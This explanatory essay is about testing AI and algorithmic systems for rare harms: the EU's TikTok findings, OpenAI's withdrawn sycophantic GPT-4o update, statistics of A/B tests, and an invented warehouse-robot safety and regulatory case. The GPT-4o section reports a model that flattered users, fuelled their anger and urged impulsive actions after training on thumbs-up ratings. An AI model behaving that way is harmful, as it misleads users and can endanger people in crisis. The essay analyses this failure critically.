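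In November the Commission suggested that TikTok's algorithm rely more on what users explicitly ask for and stop using viewing time to choose videos, and that TikTok test the algorithm regularly (AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026)). Dropping viewing time would address the cause of the problem directly, because lingering on an upsetting video counts as interest in it. It could also make the feed worse for the many people who watch what they enjoy but never give explicit feedback, and the Commission has published no experiment comparing the two effects.

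TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November one "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). All of these findings are preliminary. The company concerned can inspect the Commission's files and respond, but independent scientists cannot check the evidence in the same way and struggle to collect their own. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission accused TikTok and Meta of denying researchers adequate access even to public data.

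In September, 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts had secured protections for children sooner. A Commission spokesman replied that the American case had taken three years, while the Commission had reached the same preliminary conclusions in two (Eunews, 2026).

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI's chat assistant, ChatGPT, provides the other test of the 2017 claim, because the company ran A/B tests on an update that it had to withdraw within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, a new version of the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT, was released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive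 actions.

OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them with a mixture of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably made the model agree with users more. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

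Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result before launch | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Generally good | None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | Ratings and usage patterns did not separate flattery from help |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Sycophancy was not on their list, and some worried more about tone and style |

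OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, but those that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. The numbers were favourable but the testers were uneasy, and the company launched because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

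A larger A/B test would not have helped, because if users like flattery, testing it on more of them only measures their approval more precisely. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied the effects of flattery on 1,604 participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

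The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers (Willison (2025)). A calculation with invented numbers supports his view. Suppose 5 percent of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 60 percent of the faulty updates and 10 percent of the others. Among 1,000 updates, they would object to 30 faulty and 95 sound ones, so an update they object to has a 24 percent chance of being faulty, compared with 5 percent for updates overall. A good A/B result should lower that figure only if faulty updates do worse in A/B tests, but an update that makes the assistant flatter users may do better. A 24 percent chance of a serious fault justifies delaying the release by a week.

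OpenAI has since promised to treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an opt-in trial phase, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The company admitted that it had not focused on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had become much more common within a year. Users had changed the operating domain, and the tests had not been updated to cover the change.

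OpenAI's account is candid but gives no A/B test figures and no estimate of how many people the update hurt. Four days may have been too short for much lasting damage. Still, a reply that encourages someone in a crisis to act rashly can cause harm the same day, so the 2017 paper's description of delayed consequences does not fit this product.

### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI published its first estimates of such cases in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company also reported that a newer model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory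 answers in such conversations, by its own standards.

Jason Nagata, who studies young people's technology use at the University of California, San Francisco, told the BBC that even 0.07 percent can be quite a few people at this scale. Steven Adler, who once led product safety work at OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* that the company had given no figures for earlier months, so nobody could tell whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

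The percentages also depend heavily on the detector. If it wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000, 400,000 of the 560,000 weekly cases would be false. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. Even with exact counts, we would not know how many of these people ChatGPT had made worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts without ever using a chat assistant, and some of those who confide in one may be better off for it. To separate the model's effect from distress that users would have had anyway, OpenAI would have to randomly assign users to different versions of the model and compare the outcomes.

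### A rare harm in an A/B test

Such a comparison runs into a problem of numbers when the harm is rare. Suppose a serious harm, such as a hospital admission after a crisis, normally affects 1 user in 100,000 during a test, and a new version raises the rate by 20 percent. With 10 million users in each group, the company would expect 100 cases under the old version and 120 under the new one. Counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly their square root, so the difference in standard errors is

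z = (120 − 100) / √(120 + 100) ≈ 1.35

Analysts usually call a difference significant when z exceeds 1.96. A test of this size, on 20 million users, would detect the 20 percent increase only about 27 percent of the time. If the new version passed the test and the company gave it to a billion users, the same increase would mean 12,000 people seriously harmed instead of 10,000 over an equally long period.

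The same test is extremely sensitive to other outcomes:

| Outcome, with 10 million users in each group | Old version | New version | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad clicks, up 1% | 100,000 | 101,000 | 2.2 |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning (0.15%), up 20% | 15,000 | 18,000 | 16.5 |
| Rare serious harm, up 20% | 100 | 120 | 1.35 |
| The same harm, if the company learns of one case in ten | 10 | 12 | 0.43 |

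The company could therefore be sure that a change increased clicks and have almost no idea whether it increased hospital admissions. The last row is probably the most realistic, because hospitals don't report admissions to app makers.

An insignificant result is also easy to misread as evidence of no increase. With 120 cases against 100, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from an 8 percent fall to a 56 percent rise. Even 100 cases in each group would be compatible with a rise of about 32 percent. A stricter rule would require the company to show that any increase is below a limit it chose beforehand. If the limit is 10 percent and the two groups have equal counts, the company would need about 850 cases in each group to pass, or 85 million users per group.

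The test would need about 43 million users per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 20 percent rise. A large platform has that many, but the test would expose 43 million people to a version that may hurt them. Testing only people at high risk would take about 860,000 per group if the normal rate among them is 1 in 2,000. But few ethics committees would approve giving a suspect product to the users it is most likely to harm.

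It is usually more practical to test for early signs that are more common than the harm itself. In the table, signs of suicidal planning are frequent enough that a test with a million users per group would detect a 20 percent rise, with a z of 5.2. For a feed, the early sign could be night-time use by minors. The company would still need separate evidence that the sign rises and falls with the harm. For example, if a model responded coldly to distress, conversations with signs of suicidal planning might become less frequent only because people stopped confiding in it.

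Frequent updates add another difficulty, because each one may change the rate of harm too little for any test to detect. Ten updates that each raise the rate of a rare harm by 2 percent raise it by 22 percent in total. If the base rate is 1 in 100,000, a test would need almost 4 billion users in each group to detect a single 2 percent increase. Detecting the 22 percent increase would take about 36 million users per group, so a company could do it by keeping a random group of users on the old version for a year and comparing them with everyone else.

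## A warehouse operator decides whether to deploy a robot

A warehouse with a hundred workers is too small to detect a rare harm by experiment, which can be difficult even for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The warehouse's managers must therefore decide whether to deploy a robot before they have any injury data of their own. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

A firm is considering replacing some of its forklifts with mobile robots that carry pallets. A camera on each robot feeds a learned detector that recognizes people several metres away, so the robot can slow down early for a person and steer around a stray box. A laser scanner near the floor uses no machine learning and triggers an emergency stop when anything enters the zone directly ahead. The detector has worked at other sites, but this warehouse has dim aisles and shiny plastic wrap on most pallets.

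### A limit on the risk of injury

Before considering money, the managers rule out any option that would give the most exposed worker more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury per year. That worker meets a moving robot 2,000 times a year. The detector misses the worker in 1 encounter out of 5,000 if it works on this site, and in 1 out of 300 if it does not. One miss in 100 would cause a serious injury if nothing else stopped the robot, and in 1 case out of 1,000 the scanner fails to stop it in time.

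| Design | Yearly risk if the detector works | Yearly risk if it does not | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 1 in 250 | 1 in 15 | no |
| Camera and scanner | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 15,000 | yes |

The camera alone is too dangerous even if the detector works. Adding the scanner keeps the risk within the limit whether or not the detector works, provided the two devices fail independently. They may not, because a worker leaning out from a ladder may be above the scanner's beam and also in a posture that was rare in the detector's training data. If such cases caused the scanner to fail in 1 in 100 of the encounters the detector misses, the risk with a poor detector would be 1 in 1,500, well over the limit. Keeping the forklifts also carries risk, so the managers should apply the same limit to them.

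The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a given context, and say that setting it requires dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. The same aircraft can have one limit in commercial service and another in military use. Setting the limit too high endangers people, and setting it too low blocks useful inventions. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most any large group of workers should bear, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, employers must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Since a job has many hazards, a single machine should account for only a small part of the total risk. A firm can also consult its workers and compare the robots with the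 equipment they would replace.

If the firm traded injuries against profit, it would keep the profit while the workers suffered the injuries. Suppose it expects to gain 100 in the first year and counts each serious injury as a loss of 1,000. With the camera alone and a working detector, ten workers would each face a 1 in 250 risk of serious injury. The expected loss would be 40, so the firm would still appear to gain 60. Under this rule, a more profitable contract would justify a higher injury rate, although the workers would be no better off.

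The limit protects individual workers from bearing too much risk for other people's benefit. An economist could object that any limit implicitly puts a price on safety, because the firm could always spend more on it, and that the same money might prevent more injuries at the loading dock. This is a good reason to compare costs and benefits among the options within the limit, but a weaker reason to drop the limit. The estimates are less precise than a sharp limit implies, so the firm should be wary of an option that only just passes.

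### What a trial is worth

The managers can now compare rejecting the robots, deploying them at once and running a supervised trial first. All three options keep the scanner. If the detector works on this site, deployment gains 100. If it does not, the scanner keeps bringing the robots to an abrupt halt, and the firm loses 200 in retrofit and downtime. The managers put the probability that it works at 0.7, so the expected value of deploying at once is

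0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

Rejecting the robots has a value of 0, so deployment is slightly better. The trial would pass 90 percent of sound systems and 20 percent of unsound ones. If the firm deploys only after a pass, the expected value before paying for the trial is

0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 = 63 − 12 = 51

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves the decision's expected result. Here it is 51 − 10 = 41, so the firm should pay up to 41 for the trial. A perfect test would be worth 70 − 10 = 60, because the firm would gain 100 in the 70 percent of cases where the detector works and lose nothing in the others. The probability that the detector works rises from 70 to 91 percent after a pass and falls to 23 percent after a failure.

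In a trial of 500 staged approaches, where a single miss means failure, a detector that misses 1 person in 5,000 would pass about 90 percent of the time, and one that misses 1 in 300 would pass about 19 percent. But a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 would pass about 61 percent of the time, so the managers need to decide beforehand whether that miss rate would be good enough.

The trial is valuable mainly because it can screen out unsound systems. If the supplier runs the trial in a bright, empty aisle and 80 percent of unsound systems pass, deploying after a pass is worth only 15, and the trial's value falls from 41 to 5.

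The answer also depends on the prior, which is the probability the managers start with:

| Prior probability that the detector works | Deploy at once | Deploy only after a pass | Most the trial is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −110 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | −50 | 25 | 25 |
| 67% | 0 | 47 | 47 |
| 70% | 10 | 51 | 41 |
| 80% | 40 | 64 | 24 |
| 90% | 70 | 77 | 7 |
| 95% | 85 | 83.5 | 0 |

Information has value only if it could change the decision. The trial therefore has no value if the firm's prior is below about 31 percent, where it should reject the robots even if they pass, or above 94 percent, where it should deploy them even if they fail. The trial is worth most at a prior of two-thirds, where deploying at once and rejecting are equally good. If the trial costs 15, it is the best option for any prior between about 42 and 85 percent.

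### When no prior can be defended

The managers might have taken their 70 percent from the supplier's report that the detector worked at 14 of 20 earlier sites. Even if those sites were a random sample, the 95 percent interval would run from about 46 to 88 percent, and the supplier may have started with the easiest warehouses. But the managers may not need an exact figure, because a trial costing 15 is the best option across nearly the whole range.

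If they can't defend even a range, they can use minimax regret, which also favours the trial. The trial's largest regret is 55, compared with 100 for rejecting the robots and 200 for deploying at once. This rule still depends on the trial's pass rates, but the firm can influence those by changing the number and difficulty of the staged approaches.

The firm can also reduce its possible loss. If the supplier agrees to cover 150 of the 200, deploying immediately breaks even at a prior of one-third instead of two-thirds. Starting with one aisle has a similar effect, because removing two robots costs much less than removing twenty.

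A supplier's guarantee protects the firm's money but not its workers, so the injury limit needs a stricter approach. If the managers can't defend a single miss rate for the detector, they should use the worst credible rate to check the limit. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology, likewise recommends precaution where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe.

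### The evidence to request

Documents cost much less than a trial, so the firm should ask for them first. According to the National Academies, buyers in lower-risk sectors commonly accept demonstrations or testimonials. For safety-critical systems, the committee wants manufacturers to show that a product is safe enough before broad use. The firm can turn that principle into a list of requests:

| Evidence | What to ask | Uncertainty it reduces |
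|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | What lighting, speeds, floors and clothing did the supplier design for? | Whether this warehouse is inside the operating domain |
| Data origin | Where do the training images come from, and whom do they show? | How far the site and its workers differ from the training data |
| Hazard analysis | Which accidents did the supplier consider, and what prevents each one? | Whether a serious hazard has no safeguard |
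| Tests in the site's own conditions | How many people does the detector miss in these aisles, on each shift? | The miss rate here |
| A tested fallback | How often does the robot stop in time when the detector gives no warning? | The harm that follows a detector error |
| Control of updates | Who can change the software, and which tests follow a change? | Whether today's evidence will apply to next month's version |
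| Incident history | How many injuries and near misses occurred, over how many operating hours? | How often failures occur in ordinary use |
| Independent assessment | Who checked the evidence, what could they see and who paid them? | Whether the supplier has judged its own work too kindly |

The tested fallback deserves the most attention because the injury limit depends on it. If the detector does not work in this warehouse, the scanner must not fail in more than 1 case out of 667. By the rule of three, the supplier would need about 2,000 stops without a failure to support that figure. An automated rig could run these tests in about 33 hours at one a minute, with the camera switched off and a dummy in the robot's path. The tests should include low, leaning and partly hidden dummies, since 2,000 repetitions of an easy stop would provide little evidence about the ladder case.

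The firm can begin the site tests with a silent trial, in which it records the detector's output but does not let it control the robot. A test in June may miss the December peak, when temporary staff arrive and pallets fill the aisles. So the firm should also stage crowded conditions, with people kneeling, pushing carts and stepping out from behind stacks.

The IET advises controlling changes to the hardware, data, algorithm and outside software libraries as well as the main program. The firm could repeat the 500 approaches after every change and require the supplier to keep the previous version available. It should also vary some of them so that the supplier can't tune the detector to a fixed test.

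The IET groups its advice under ten "pillars of assurance", including security and human factors, which the list covers only indirectly. Workers who learn that the robots always stop may start walking in front of them. If this doubled the most exposed worker's encounters from 2,000 to 4,000 a year, the risk with a poor detector would rise to 1 in 7,500, which is above the limit, even though both devices would work as before.

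Once the robots are running, the scanner can also check the detector. Each time it stops a robot for a person the detector did not report, the firm has found a miss. With 4,000 encounters a week across the site, a working detector would miss about one person a week and a poor one about 13. If the scanner catches most of these misses, the firm can suspend the robots after, say, five misses in a week, long before it could learn anything from injuries.

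### Why suppliers withhold evidence

A supplier may have good reasons to refuse some of these requests. Training data and test methods can be trade secrets. Images may show identifiable workers at other companies, and confidentiality agreements may cover incident reports. A detailed list of conditions in which the detector fails could help someone sabotage the robots. Lawyers may also fear that an internal hazard analysis will be disclosed in a lawsuit, which gives a company an incentive to write less down.

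The supplier may also have no evidence to give, or may know that the results are bad. The firm usually can't tell why a supplier refused, but the refusal can still be informative. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers whose detector would work here share their test results, compared with 30 percent of those whose detector would not. A refusal then lowers the probability that the detector works from 70 to 40 percent. At 40 percent, deploying at once has an expected value of −80, and the trial is worth 12 but costs 15, so the firm should reject the robots unless the supplier agrees to share its results. If both kinds of supplier refuse equally often, for instance because their lawyers all give the same advice, the probability stays at 70 percent after a refusal.

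The firm can often get the evidence without seeing all the underlying material. An independent assessor can inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the images include dim aisles and people in similar clothing. The supplier can remove customers' names from incident reports and still give the operating hours. The firm can also test the robot on its own site, which reveals no trade secrets. If the supplier refuses all of these and also refuses to share any of the possible loss, the firm has little reason to trust its claims.

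The firm has the most influence before it signs, so the contract should give it access to test results and logs, notice of updates and of incidents elsewhere, and the right to stop using the robots without penalty if agreed limits are exceeded.

### Functional safety and robot standards

IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard on which the carmakers' ISO 26262 builds, applies to electronic and programmable systems in many industries and defines four safety integrity levels. The National Academies say traffic lights could need level 1, the least demanding, and give an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of level 4. For a function in continuous or frequent use, level 2 allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million.

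A learned detector is far from that range. If a robot meets ten people an hour and its detector misses 1 in 5,000, the detector will miss someone about every 500 hours, or 2,000 times as often as level 2 allows. The comparison is rough, since most misses hurt nobody, but the gap is large enough that the design relies on the scanner for the emergency stop.

The standard also recommends particular software development methods, and the IET notes that the methods behind AI are very different. Developers therefore need other arguments to justify a learned component. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes, depending on whether existing functional-safety standards are enough, additional methods can fill the gap, or no known methods can. It also describes ways to limit the damage from errors, such as using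 a conventional function to keep an AI component within safe bounds, as the scanner does for the camera.

ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including many robots that carry pallets, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots such as mechanical arms. Tests for driverless trucks traditionally use cylinders to represent a leg and a person lying on the floor. These tests suit a laser scanner, which reacts to any solid object, but are a poor test of a learned detector, which might correctly ignore a cylinder, or stop for one and still miss a kneeling worker. A certificate based on them is evidence about the scanner, so the firm still needs to test the detector with realistic human figures.

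### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, robot makers will have to follow *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive applies. The manufacturer must assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, then, in order, remove hazards where possible, protect people from those that remain, and warn users about what is left.

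Under the regulation, autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Where a supervisory function is relevant, the machine must not be able to run when that function is off. The supervisor must receive alerts about dangerous situations, so the warehouse will need someone with the time and training to respond.

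Two provisions help with the evidence request. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment needed. The machine must also identify its safety-related software at all times in an easily accessible form, so the firm can check whether the version has changed. The regulation requires a five-year log of safety software versions, but only to prove compliance to an authority that makes a reasoned request, so a buyer must negotiate to see it.

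It is less clear who must check a learned detector. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside assessment is compulsory for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but the regulation does not define that phrase. Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether it covers only models that keep learning in use, or also the more common kind whose parameters changed during training and are now fixed. Under the narrow reading, a supplier that fully follows harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance) may be able to assess a fixed detector itself. The firm should ask which reading the supplier used, because commissioning its own assessment would be worth more if no outsider has checked the detector.

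The firm could also take on the manufacturer's duties if it changes the robots itself. This can happen if it retrains the detector in a way the manufacturer did not plan and the change creates a hazard that calls for new protective devices. Testing the detector on the firm's own images does not carry this risk.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives duties to deployers as well as developers. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and, where it controls the input data, ensure that they are relevant and representative. It must monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend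 use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when and where these duties apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

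The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly. Article 26 is not one of them, so the firm will not have these duties for the robot's person detector, even after August 2028. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and incident reporting, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26.

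The firm still has duties under ordinary workplace safety law, which requires employers to assess risks and protect their staff. The AI Act also lets member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The firm would be wise to follow most of Article 26 even where no law requires it. Workers who know about the trial can report near misses that sensors do not record.

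The firm's legal position changes if it also uses AI to manage its staff. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the areas with the December 2027 date. Software that assigns tasks based on workers' individual behaviour, or uses the robots' cameras to rate workers' performance, could be high-risk as an employment use, and Article 26 would then apply to it directly. If software of the same type and model was already on the market before the December 2027 date, the duties generally begin only when its design changes significantly. The firm should therefore ask the supplier what else the cameras record and who can use the images.
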